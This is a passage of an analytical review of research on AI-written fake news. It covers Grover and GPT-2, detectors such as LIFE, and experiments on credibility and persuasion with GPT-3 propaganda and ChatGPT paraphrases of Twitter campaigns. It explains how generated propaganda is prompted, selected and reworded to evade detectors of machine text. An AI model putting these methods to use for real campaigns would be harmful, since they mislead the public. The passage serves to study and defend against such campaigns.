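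People did much better than GPT-4o on local news, spotting 67% of the fakes against 29%. Presumably many of them knew the university and the area, while the model's training data included little about either. GPT-4o did better on stories that their creators had revised by hand, spotting 77% against 38% for people. Both comparisons rest on few stories, since the percentages fit totals of 24 local stories and 13 revised ones.

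### Judging truth and judging origin

A reader can recognise a false claim without knowing whether a machine wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people correctly judged the truth of AI-written fake items 75.1% of the time, but their origin only 58.6% of the time. For truthful AI-written items, the figures were 65.8% and 44.6%, so more than half the time people thought a person had written them.

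Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) answer the question in their title, *Can Humans Tell?*, with a firm "no". They collected 2,318 judgments on news written by six language models and by people, and found no significant difference in how human the two kinds of text seemed. But about 98% of the texts were machine-written, which would leave only around 46 judgments of human writing if participants saw all the texts equally often. The total of 2,318 is also inconsistent with their statement that each of the 1,054 participants judged at least five texts, which would make more than 5,000 judgments.

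Suspicion alone does not seem to help readers tell real news from fake. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) reports that more suspicious people were no more accurate. This fits the competition results, where wary readers rejected many real stories.

### Traces of the prompt

A prompt leak is visible to anyone who reads the article. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) looked for a statistical trace instead, in *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection*. They instruct a language model to produce fake news, then run an existing article through it and record the probability it gives to each word that actually comes next. An article of *N* words gets the score

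$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p(w_i)$$

where *p*(*w<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability of the *i*th word given the instruction and the earlier words. A word with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.05 adds 3.00. A low score therefore means that the article is close to what the model would have written under that instruction.

Fake articles from GPT-3.5 tended to score lower than true articles from the same model, and the difference was statistically significant in 55% of 4,084 pairs. That share rose to 72% when the researchers used only the most important sentences, which they found by removing each sentence in turn and measuring how much a classifier's output changed.

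The full detector, LIFE, reached 93.7% accuracy on celebrity news, against 90.8% for the best rival. On political news it led by 90.0% to 88.3%, but that dataset has only 229 articles. Only a fifth of them were set aside for testing, so the lead amounts to less than one article.

The true and false articles in these two tests were both machine-written, so LIFE could not succeed just by recognising machine text. This partly solves the problem that Schuster and colleagues raised. But the trace may be weaker when somebody gives a chatbot a false claim and asks for an ordinary news story, as many of the Penn State participants did, than when somebody asks for fake news outright. The test articles also came from models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, which are now several generations old.

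### How laboratory fakes differ from real ones

Much of this research depends on the same celebrity gossip. GossipCop supplied all the source articles for *MegaFake*, some of those for LLMFake and most of those for LIFE. Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) also used it in *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*. They simulated a news recommendation system and found that real stories gradually lost their ranking advantage over fake ones as machine-written news entered the system. Celebrity gossip is reasonably close to the death hoaxes about Jackie Chan, but it is a poor guide to false stories about wars or elections.

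Fake articles made for research have also tended to contain too much false content. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, with a dataset of 6,798 fake articles based on methods used by the competition's participants. GPT-5 mini wrote most of them from claims that Snopes had checked. In one category, the model received a true claim and background from a different story on a similar topic, so the article misleads by combining them.

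Making fakes reliably was still difficult. Two researchers checked 480 early samples and flagged 49. In 17 of these, the model had corrected the false statement it was supposed to support, and in another 18, nobody could tell whether the story was true. Detectors built on advanced reasoning models caught nearly all the completely invented stories in the finished dataset but were unreliable when the falsehood was subtle and most of the article was accurate. More than half of the false articles that Huang and colleagues had collected from real sites were of that kind.

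Most of these tests also show participants only the text, without the evidence that investigators find most useful. Schenk recognised hoaxes by searching for other copies, and Bengani and Manach looked at who owned a site and how much it published.

Most test sets are also roughly half fake, whereas a news platform might have 20 fakes in every 1,000 articles. A detector that classified 90% of both kinds correctly would catch 18 of the fakes but wrongly flag 98 of the 980 genuine articles, so about 84% of the articles it flagged would be genuine.

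## Grover and GPT-2: whole fake articles from a headline

In 2019, two language models, Grover and GPT-2, could write a complete new news article from a headline or an opening sentence. They did not need a real article to alter, as PropaNews did, or a person to write fixed text, as a template does. Both models are long obsolete. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence built Grover to study how people might mass-produce fake news and how to detect it. OpenAI's GPT-2 was a general-purpose model.

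### How Grover learned to write news

Zellers and colleagues trained Grover on RealNews, a collection of articles from the 5,000 news sites in Google News. They took the training articles from copies saved between December 2016 and March 2019 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept articles from April 2019 for testing. After they removed duplicates, the training text was 120 gigabytes.

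GPT-2 treated a document as a single run of text. Grover treated an article as five fields, and learned the probability of all of them together:

$$p(\text{domain}, \text{date}, \text{authors}, \text{headline}, \text{body})$$

The domain is the address of the website, which also indicates the style of writing to expect.

A language model writes from left to right, so the order of an article's fields matters. A model trained only on headlines that came before the body could not easily write a headline for a finished article. Training on every possible order would solve this, but five fields have 5! = 120 orders. Instead, the training program randomly split each article's fields into two groups, kept a standard order within each group, and had Grover predict the first group and then the second. Each field can go into either group, so there are at most 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 arrangements, and any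 field can still come last. The program also left out individual fields 10% of the time, and everything except the body 35% of the time, so that Grover could handle missing information.

A user could therefore fill in some fields and have Grover write the rest. If the user entered the address of an Oakford newspaper, a date and the headline about purple benches, Grover would write the article, make up a reporter's name, and then replace the headline with one that fit the article better.

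The researchers measured how well Grover predicted real news by its perplexity, which is *e<sup>s</sup>*, where *s* is the same average that LIFE later used as its score. The largest Grover reached a perplexity of 8.7 when it was given the other four fields, about the same as a model that gives every word a probability of 1/9. Having those fields lowered the perplexity by 0.6 to 0.9 points, depending on the model's size. Two versions of GPT-2 with the same design as the smaller Grovers did more than five points worse, possibly because their training text included much besides news.

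The largest Grover model had 1.5 billion parameters and took two weeks to train. Zellers and colleagues put the cost at $25,000, plus $10,000 to obtain the data.

Grover could also imitate templates. RealNews included some sites that publish truthful stories from templates, such as American Banking News. The researchers found that Grover could easily write convincing copies of these stories, but it would make up the figures.

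### How readers rated its articles

The researchers collected 100 articles of each of four kinds: real news, propaganda written by people, and Grover's versions of both. The propaganda came from sites such as InfoWars and Natural News. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each article from 1 to 3 on how consistent its style was, how much sense its content made, and how trustworthy its source seemed.

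Raters gave the human-written propaganda an average trustworthiness score of 2.19 and Grover's versions 2.42. The difference was statistically significant, and about the same as if one rater in four had scored the articles one grade higher. Grover's ordinary news, however, scored lower than real news.

Grover received the headline and other details of a propaganda article, wrote a new body and then changed the headline. Zellers and colleagues describe this as rewriting propaganda, although Grover worked without the original body. Its articles matched their headlines less closely than the human-written ones did (2.64 against 2.85 out of 3).

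One of their examples suggests why readers might still have preferred Grover's versions. A Natural News article against fluoride in drinking water scored 1.7 for trustworthiness. Grover's version, written from the same headline in the style of the Huffington Post, scored 2.7, although it warned about a "fluoride vaccine". The original called government studies a sham, while Grover's was calmer and mentioned doctors from Harvard and Duke. The trustworthiness question was mainly about style, so the ratings are evidence of how realistic the articles seemed rather than how well they persuaded readers.

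### Grover as a detector of its own text

The researchers turned Grover into a detector by adding a small classifier and training it on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people. The table shows how often detectors of different sizes classified new articles correctly. Half of these articles were by Grover, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Detector | Articles from Grover with 124 million parameters | Articles from Grover with 355 million | Articles from Grover with 1.5 billion |
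|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, 124 million | 90.0% | 79.4% | 71.3% |
| Grover, 355 million | 98.7% | 91.0% | 79.5% |
| Grover, 1.5 billion | 99.8% | 98.7% | 91.6% |
| Best detector built on another model | 93.7% | 78.9% | 70.1% |

The researchers' main result was that Grover detected its own articles with 92% accuracy, against 73% for the best alternative, though their detailed results give 70.1% for the alternative. Much of that lead came from Grover's larger size. The other detectors had at most 355 million parameters, and a Grover detector of that size scored 79.5% on the same articles.

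The way Grover selected words made its articles easier to detect. It was trained only to continue text written by people, so it had not learned to recover from its own odd word choices, and its articles became less like human writing as they went on. Top-p sampling reduced this problem, and the reader test used it with a threshold of 0.96.

But discarding the least likely words leaves a trace too, because people do use them. If Grover's probabilities were accurate, the chance that a person would write *n* words without once using a discarded one would be

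$$0.96^n$$

which is 1.7% for 100 words and about 1 in 12 million for 400. A long article with no unlikely words is therefore suspicious, and another copy of Grover is well placed to notice, since it ranks words in much the same way. Detection was hardest with thresholds between about 0.94 and 0.98, where neither problem was at its worst.

The 92% accuracy also depended on having thousands of articles from the model being detected. With at most a few hundred, accuracy stayed around 50%. It rose to about 78% when the researchers added articles from a smaller Grover to the training set. A platform facing a new operator would often have few examples, because it can collect them only after it has identified some of the operator's sites. Zellers and colleagues therefore argued for releasing powerful generators so that defenders could train detectors on their output, and they gave Grover to other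 researchers.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI was more cautious about releasing GPT-2. The model was trained on eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, like the largest Grover. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced that it would hold this version back because of concerns about misuse, including misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

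OpenAI immediately published the smallest version, which Weiss used for his Medicaid comments. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the delays gave OpenAI time to study each version before releasing a larger one.

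During those nine months, OpenAI watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and other skilled groups would be much harder to observe. Withholding the model was also becoming less useful, since two students at Brown University had published a similar one.

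OpenAI found that the best detector of generated text is not always the generator itself, which partly contradicted the Grover team. Its best detector used RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and recognised output from the full GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. RoBERTa did better than a GPT-2 detector of the same size. Accuracy passed 90% once a text had about 70 words, but it depended on how the user had sampled the text. OpenAI also warned that releasing a generator helps people misuse it as well as detect its output.

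The policy remained controversial. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), some people still recommended staged releases, but this approach works only if nobody leaks the model early. In 2022, for example, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and the model leaked 12 days later.

### Three experiments on GPT-2's credibility

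OpenAI gave Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and her colleague Miles McCain early access to GPT-2. With Miles Brundage, who worked for OpenAI, they ran three experiments on how readers responded to the model's news stories. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) presents the main results, some of which OpenAI used in deciding about the model's release.

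The first experiment began with a New York Times report about a North Korean cargo ship, the Wise Honest, which the United States had seized. The researchers gave three versions of GPT-2 the first one or two sentences and had each continue the story. About 1,500 people on Mechanical Turk, roughly 500 for each version, then read one of the continuations or, in some cases, the original. They rated its credibility on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not at all credible".

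Readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. They found stories from the two larger versions credible around 75% of the time, statistically similar to the rate for the real article. One story from the middle-sized version scored higher than the real article.

All the stories began with the genuine opening from the New York Times, which may have made the rest easier to believe. More than half of the readers had a college degree, compared with about a third of Americans.

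In the second experiment, 1,506 people read about a caravan of migrants heading for the United States. The original articles were a left-leaning one from the Huffington Post, a neutral one from the Associated Press and a right-leaning one from Fox News. Some people read an original, others a GPT-2 version, and others a GPT-2 version with a disclaimer. Readers' own politics affected how credible they found the stories. The researchers then asked them about immigration levels and the border wall, and found that reading the texts did little to change their views on policy. A single story may be too little to shift an opinion on such a familiar subject. Later experiments with GPT-3 tested persuasion more directly.

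For the third experiment, a script replaced the human editors and removed stories with common defects, such as stray advertisements. Readers then rated clarity, accuracy and believability separately. Going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters improved the stories less than going from 355 million to 774 million, and the gain came mostly from better top stories rather than a better average.

The separate ratings help explain why the gaps were so small. Accuracy differed more between versions than clarity and believability did, but believability counted for more in readers' overall judgement. Some readers pointed out errors or missing sources and then explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* also describes readers who noticed mistakes in grammar or fact but still concluded that a story was authentic.

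### Picking the best of twenty

In the first two experiments, people chose which of GPT-2's stories to use. For the North Korea test, the researchers had each version of GPT-2 write about 20 continuations and kept the three or four most readable. For the migrant test, two people ranked 20 outputs and the researchers used the best. OpenAI also hand-picked the samples in its announcement. The company said GPT-2 produced something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones.

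Selection can make a poor generator look good. If each attempt has a probability *q* of being usable, the chance of getting at least one usable story from *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If each story has a 10% chance of being presentable (*q* = 0.1) and the model writes 20 of them (*n* = 20), the chance of getting at least one presentable story is 88%. Readers who see only that story cannot tell how many failures came before it. This is also why the first experiment revealed less about the differences between versions than the third did.

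A fake news operator could do the same, so the selection is realistic. But reading 20 articles to publish one removes much of the saving in labour, unless the operator has low standards or good filtering software.

### Contradictions, invented facts and drift

Without that selection, some output was nonsense. In one discarded continuation of the North Korea story, GPT-2 digressed at length about Easter cake, coconut and chocolate chip pancakes. OpenAI said the model sometimes repeated itself, changed topic unnaturally, or described fires burning under water.

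The selected stories also had serious faults. In one from the smallest version tested, an ambassador talks about "legitimate game-show celebrations" in connection with a nuclear test. In another, Congressman Ted Lieu chairs a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee" that does not exist. A third describes DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. The study's *Appendix* (2020) gives the last two as examples of errors the researchers screened out, but both appear in the stories it lists as shown to readers. If readers did see these errors, the 66% credibility rating is more striking.

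Larger versions wrote smoother sentences but still did not keep the facts consistent. In one story from the full model, North Korea's ambassador is a man named Hwang in the first new paragraph and a man named Han, who has held the job since December, in the next. The first sentence of the original report did not name the ship, so GPT-2 supplied a name when given only that sentence. One story called the ship the Cheonan, a South Korean warship that sank in 2010, and another called it the Maersk Alabama, which pirates hijacked in 2009.

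Grover had similar problems. Under a Guardian headline about a "festival of Britain" that might anger the Irish, it wrote about a Brexit conference and never mentioned a festival again. Raters still gave the article full marks for style and content. Perhaps they judged whether each paragraph sounded like the Guardian without checking it against the headline.

GPT-2 made different mistakes in every story, so a fact-checker could not search for them as they could for the grammatical slip in the visa hoax. A reader who knew that the committee did not exist could still recognize that story as fake.

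### Why style is poor evidence of falsehood

Zellers and colleagues treated all machine text as fake, although honest writers use language models too. Schuster and colleagues objected that a model's style also doesn't reliably show whether its text is true. People often write differently when they lie, but a language model produces false sentences in the same way as true ones.

To test this, they had Grover answer questions about CNN articles and added each answer to the article as an extra sentence. They discarded the 29% of answers that were nonsensical and checked whether the rest were true. Even after training on examples, Grover's detector could tell true additions from false ones only 71% of the time. Always guessing the more common label would have scored 51%. Some of the detector's advantage over guessing came from length, because longer answers had more room for a false statement.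 On answers of up to ten words, its accuracy fell to 62%.

A second test used articles from the New York Times. A program removed "not" or "no" from some sentences and inserted it in others, keeping the total number of these words the same. It used GPT-2 to help choose places where the extra word would sound natural. The detector was right 53% of the time when each article had two changes, barely better than guessing, and 65% of the time when each had ten.

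The same detector was very good at recognising machine text. It distinguished untouched human-written articles from ones that GPT-2 had extended by a single sentence, about 1% of the text, with 95% accuracy.

Two volunteers judged about 100 of the CNN additions. The one who had only the text scored 0.68 out of a perfect 1, and the one who could look things up scored 0.84. With one person in each condition, differences in skill could explain some of the gap, but checking a claim against other sources can help show whether it is true, which a style detector can't do.

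The objection has become more important as honest use of AI has grown. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports the finding in its title. A platform that treated all machine-written articles as fake news would now remove a good deal of legitimate journalism.

### The faults that remain

*A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) cites an experiment in which untrained people recognised GPT-3's text no better than chance, and training raised their accuracy only to 55%.

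Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that some readers do far better. They collected 150 articles from publications such as the Associated Press and National Geographic, and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro write a counterpart to each. The models received the title, subtitle, publication and desired length, much like the fields Grover's users filled in.

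Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the GPT-4o articles as machine-written, but also 52% of the human ones. Five people who often used such models for writing flagged 93% of the GPT-4o articles and about 4% of the human ones. By majority vote, the frequent users misjudged only one of the 300 articles. They were not a random sample, because the researchers looked for people with a similar background after one of the first five readers did almost perfectly.

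The experts' most common clue was vocabulary that models overuse, such as "vibrant", "crucial" and "testament". They also noticed formulaic sentences, predictable organisation and vague, optimistic endings. They rarely needed an error as obvious as a fire burning under water. Human reporters repeatedly used "says", while the models more often used verbs like "notes" and "explains". Grammatical mistakes had become a sign of a human author, though the inexperienced readers took them as a sign of a machine.

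Some of these habits are easy to hide from some readers. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the known signs of AI writing, one of the five experts missed every machine-written article, although the majority vote was still correct on all of them. Two versions of Pangram's detector, which NewsGuard uses, caught 90% and 97% of these articles.

Professional editors have similar complaints. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had three editors mark faults in news articles from the same collection and in short answers to questions. In a sample that all three marked, about 75% of the texts had structural problems such as repetition, 69% had irrelevant material, 51% had poor coherence and 31% had factual problems. These figures include human-written texts, so they don't show how much worse the models were. Shaib and colleagues also cite earlier research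 showing that language models often repeat certain sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun. These sequences, called syntactic templates, resemble the repeated sentence trees that Nguyen and Labbé found in SCIgen's papers.

Invented facts are harder to measure this way. Russell and colleagues asked only who had written an article, and Loth and colleagues checked their machine-written texts for factual consistency before showing them to anyone. Loth and colleagues found that readers rated text from small models with seven billion parameters as no less human than text from GPT-4o. All the models in these studies are now several generations old, so the words typical of their writing may already be out of date as clues.

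## Do readers respond differently? Two persuasion experiments

The readers in these studies judged who had written an article or whether its source seemed trustworthy, which measures realism rather than persuasiveness. Kreps and colleagues also asked about opinions, and found that GPT-2's stories about a migrant caravan barely changed readers' views on immigration. Two later experiments focused on persuasion. One compared articles by GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, with real foreign propaganda, and the other compared copied social media posts with ChatGPT's paraphrases of them.

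### GPT-3 against Russian and Iranian propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, started with six English-language articles of 151 to 308 words. Journalists or researchers had traced all six to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia. The team summed up each article's main point in one sentence, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border, or that the United States had attacked places in Syria to gain control of an oil-rich region. Several of these claims were false or debatable.

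GPT-3 then wrote three new articles on each topic. Its prompt contained one or two sentences from the original article that made its main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style and length. The researchers threw out texts that were too short or too long and used all the rest, whereas Kreps and colleagues had picked the best of about 20.

In December 2021, 8,221 American adults took the survey. Each person first said how much they agreed with four of the six claims, chosen at random, without reading anything about them. These answers were the control. They then read one article on each of the other two topics and said how much they agreed with those claims. Because the topics each person read about were random, any difference in agreement should come from the articles.

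| What people had read on the topic | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles that made the intended point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| Best GPT-3 article on each topic, edited prompt | 52.7% |

If *a*<sub>0</sub> is the share who agree without an article and *a*<sub>1</sub> the share who agree after reading one, the share of doubters that the article wins over is

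$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

assuming that it turns nobody against the claim. That gives about 30% for the original propaganda and 25% for GPT-3's unselected articles.

More readers agreed with the original propaganda than trusted it. Only 38.7% found it trustworthy, and 52.4% thought it was well written. GPT-3's articles scored at least as high on both measures. Some of the readers who agreed would have done so without reading the propaganda, but the figures suggest that an article can persuade people who don't especially trust it.

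The effects are much larger than those of GPT-2's immigration stories, probably because few Americans had thought much about medical shortages in Syria or control of its oil. Participants also gave their opinions immediately after reading the article, by responding to a sentence that closely matched its main point. Some may have been reporting what they had just learned rather than a lasting belief.

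### What a human editor added

Two of GPT-3's 18 articles never made the claim they were supposed to make. Leaving them out reduced the gap between GPT-3 and the real propaganda from 3.9 percentage points to 1.8, which was no longer statistically significant. A policy brief by Goldstein and colleagues goes slightly too far in attributing the gap to these two articles, because nearly half of it remained without them and a few other articles, including two about the border wall, also did worse than the originals.

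The original propaganda contained typos and grammatical errors, perhaps because its writers were not native speakers. To see what a fluent speaker could add, the researchers corrected the example articles and gave GPT-3 their own clear statement of each claim. Agreement rose to 46.4%, again statistically indistinguishable from the rate for the original propaganda. This editing takes little work, since one improved prompt can be used to generate any number of articles.

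The 52.7% in the last row probably overstates how persuasive GPT-3's best articles were, because the researchers picked those articles using the same survey answers that they used to measure persuasiveness. This favours articles that scored high by chance. If the readings were spread evenly over the six originals and 36 GPT-3 articles, each article had about 390 readers, and its measured agreement has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The highest-scoring of three equally persuasive articles would then come out about 2 points too high on average, so perhaps a third of the rise from 46.4% to 52.7% is luck. A propagandist could avoid the problem by testing articles on one group of readers before publishing them to everyone else.

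The experiment compared GPT-3 with clumsy propaganda rather than with the work of good writers, which is a fairly low standard. Each person also read only one article per topic, so the experiment could not measure the effect of reading several reworded versions of the same story.

### Why rewording might matter

Repeating a statement makes people more inclined to believe it, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign that it is true. Repetition can also make people think a statement is widely accepted, even if they have heard it from only one source.

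Exact repetition may make readers suspicious. If five Oakford residents complain about the purple benches in their own words, you might conclude that the town is annoyed. But if all five complaints are identical, you would probably suspect that one person wrote them, and you might resent the attempt to influence you. Paraphrasing could therefore keep the benefit of repetition while hiding the common source.

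Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested this idea with two real Twitter campaigns. Posts in #StopTheSteal claimed that the 2020 American presidential election had been stolen, and those in #Plandemic claimed that a powerful group was using Covid-19 for profit and control. To find copied posts, the researchers converted each post into a vector and linked any two posts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, much as Kao had grouped the FCC comments by meaning. They then had ChatGPT reword the copied posts while keeping their meaning and approximate length.

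The researchers measured lexical diversity by the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words, *V*, divided by the total number of words, *N*:

$$\mathrm{TTR} = \frac{V}{N}$$

Three copies of "Purple benches are a waste of money" contain 21 words, of which seven are different, so the ratio of different words to total words is 0.33. Suppose the second and third posts instead read "Painting benches purple just wastes our cash" and "What a waste, spending money on benches". Now 15 of the 21 words are different, and the ratio is 0.71. In the experiment, ChatGPT's paraphrasing raised lexical diversity by 44% on average and lowered semantic similarity by only about 7%, so the message changed very little.

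### Copies and paraphrases in a simulated feed

In mid-2024, 1,200 American adults looked at a set of posts about each campaign. Of these, 405 saw copied posts, 401 saw paraphrases, and 394 saw posts without the campaign's repeated message. In the first two groups, seven of every ten posts repeated the message. People then rated how true the claims were, how widely others accepted them, and how likely they themselves were to share a post.

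The table gives the estimated differences between groups, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. If an interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Paraphrases against control | Copies against control | Paraphrases against copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim | 0.133 (−0.021 to 0.287) | 0.006 (−0.152 to 0.164) | 0.109 (−0.019 to 0.237) |
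| Perceived consensus | 1.727 (0.246 to 3.208) | 1.200 (−0.281 to 2.680) | 0.527 (−0.960 to 2.015) |
| Willingness to share | −0.055 (−0.168 to 0.058) | −0.187 (−0.299 to −0.075) | 0.083 (−0.008 to 0.175) |

Across the whole sample, neither kind of repetition significantly increased belief in the exact claim, a related one or the campaign's broader story. Belief in the exact claims was low, averaging 2.48 on a six-point scale. By 2024 most people had presumably made up their minds about the 2020 election, whereas the claims about Syria in the GPT-3 experiment were new to many readers.

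The design may also have hidden an effect, because people rated repeated and new statements separately. Experiments on illusory truth usually have people rate both kinds together, so that the repeated ones feel easier to process by comparison.

Paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim by 0.304 points more among Republicans than among Democrats (P = 0.046). The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they tested whether party or familiarity affected each outcome. With that many tests, one result just under the usual 0.05 threshold is weak evidence.

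Copying did make people less willing to share a post. When asked what they remembered, some participants who saw the copies wrote that the messages had been copied and pasted, and noticing this may have put them off. Yet people in both groups thought the posts were trying to persuade them, with average ratings of 5.14 out of 6 for copies and 5.20 for paraphrases. Because seven of the ten posts were similar, the campaign may have been obvious however they were worded.

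### The trap in the consensus result

Paraphrases and copies did not differ significantly in their effect on perceived consensus (difference = 0.527, P = 0.487). If the two methods were equally effective, chance would produce a difference at least this large almost half the time. Paraphrases significantly increased perceived consensus compared with the control (*b* = 1.727, P = 0.022) and copies did not (*b* = 1.200, P = 0.112), but this does not show that paraphrases work better than copies.

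The wide confidence intervals explain the apparent contradiction. Each comparison with the control has a standard error of about 0.76, so an effect has to exceed about 1.48 (1.96 × 0.76) to be significant. The paraphrases' effect was 0.25 above that threshold and the copies' effect was 0.28 below it. The two effects therefore differed by only 0.53, and that difference would have had to reach about 1.5 to be significant.

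This result doesn't prove that copies and paraphrases are equally effective, because the interval for the difference, −0.960 to 2.015, includes both a modest advantage for copies and a larger one for paraphrases. If the true difference were 0.527, an experiment would need roughly 6,500 people in each group, about 16 times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The sharing result is easy to misread in the same way. Copies significantly reduced willingness to share and paraphrases did not, but the direct comparison between the two again fell short of significance (P = 0.075). It came closer to significance than the earlier comparison, so it is somewhat better evidence that rewording helps. Dash and colleagues acknowledge little evidence of a difference in persuasion for most outcomes, but they still describe paraphrasing as having distinct persuasive advantages over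 the control.

### Harder to find, if not more persuasive

The clearer advantage of paraphrasing is that it makes a campaign harder to detect. The table shows how well five detectors of machine-written text performed on the #StopTheSteal posts.

| Detector | Copied posts labelled human | Paraphrases labelled machine-written | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 49.0% | 52.9% | 51.0% |
| MAGE | 50.2% | 62.4% | 56.3% |
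| RoBERTa-MPU | 98.9% | 4.8% | 51.8% |
| Perplexity-based | 96.7% | 30.4% | 63.5% |
| OpenAI | 64.1% | 45.0% | 54.6% |

Guessing would average 50%. RoBERTa-MPU scores well in the first column only because it labelled nearly everything human. The perplexity scores of copies and paraphrases overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could have separated them well. The posts were also short, and the OpenAI detector, which dates from GPT-2's release, needed about 70 words to be reliable even on GPT-2's own text.

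However, a platform looking for copied posts would normally search for duplicates, not use a detector of machine-written text. Paraphrasing defeats a search for exact matches, as the synonym template did in Kao's count, but a search by meaning might well catch many of the paraphrases. If identical posts have a similarity of 1, a 7% drop leaves an average of about 0.93, still above the 0.9 threshold that the researchers used to find the copied posts. They did not test whether the same method would find the paraphrases.

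### The missing template

Neither experiment included a slot template. A synonym template like the one behind the FCC comments would fall between the two kinds of post that Dash and colleagues tested, because it varies the words but not the sentence structure.

The nearest evidence comes from genuine news. Graefe and Bohlken (2020), in *Automated Journalism*, combined 12 studies in which 4,473 people rated automated or human-written stories, most often about sport or finance. They expressed each difference in standard deviations:

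$$d = \frac{M_{\text{human}} - M_{\text{automated}}}{SD}$$

where *M* is the average rating. There was no overall difference in credibility (*d* = 0.0), but readers found the human-written stories far more readable (*d* = 2.8). The second figure is hard to believe. If ratings follow a bell curve, it means that a random rating of a human-written story would beat a random rating of an automated one about 98% of the time, and a short match report can't usually be that unreadable. In any case, these readers were rating honest reports, and nobody measured whether the stories changed their beliefs.

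*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested something closer to synonym slots. A language model replaced emotive words in partisan articles with milder synonyms and left the structure unchanged. This had no detectable effect on how conservative readers perceived the articles. The aim was to reduce bias rather than to deceive, but the result suggests that readers respond more to an article's argument than to individual words. If so, a good synonym template might persuade only about as well as its original text.

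### Written messages from newer models

GPT-3 and the ChatGPT model used in these experiments are long out of date. Later research on written messages suggests that once models can write coherently, further improvements bring a fairly small gain in persuasiveness.

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) showed 25,982 Americans messages of 150 to 250 words on ten political issues. The 24 models they tested ranged from tiny ones to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, among the best available in spring 2024. A message from an average-sized model moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points. No model was significantly more persuasive than messages written by the researchers. Based on the curve that best fitted the data, a model ten times the assumed size of the largest ones would gain less than one further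 percentage point.

Differences in whether the messages were legible, on topic and on the right side of the issue may explain this. This was the only feature of the messages that significantly predicted a model's success. Models that often failed at it had no persuasive effect on average, and the best models already had perfect scores on it. This fits the GPT-3 experiment, where dropping the two articles that missed the point removed about half the difference in persuasiveness between GPT-3's articles and real propaganda.

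Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, also found that messages by language models and by ordinary people were about equally persuasive. They left open whether professional campaigners could do better. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), however, charity appeals by GPT-4.5 outperformed human-written ones. The appeals were short social media posts, so this too is evidence about fixed text, though on a subject where few readers need to change their minds.

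*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest recent test of written political text. British volunteers wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals, and Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o wrote alternatives based on each volunteer's rating, notes or full text. In June 2026, 7,996 other people read some of these paragraphs and rated their agreement with each proposal before and after. The AI versions shifted readers' agreement 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than the human versions did.

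The gain was 2.87 points where the AI had greatly changed the impression a paragraph made, but there was no significant gain where it had changed that impression little. Earlier in the research, readers had rated AI-assisted paragraphs as more informative than human ones (by 23.4 points out of 100) and their writers as more confident (by 7.8). The difference was greatest when the person's own writing was weak, so an operator who already employs a good writer would probably gain less than these averages suggest.

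These texts were opinion paragraphs of about 100 words, not news articles, and the models date from 2025. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that studies disagree widely about whether models are more persuasive than people, and that differences in format and subject explain much of the disagreement.

### Conversation is a different test

Many of the most striking results about AI persuasion come from conversations, in which a chatbot can answer objections and keep adding arguments. They provide little evidence about fake news sites, which show every visitor the same articles.

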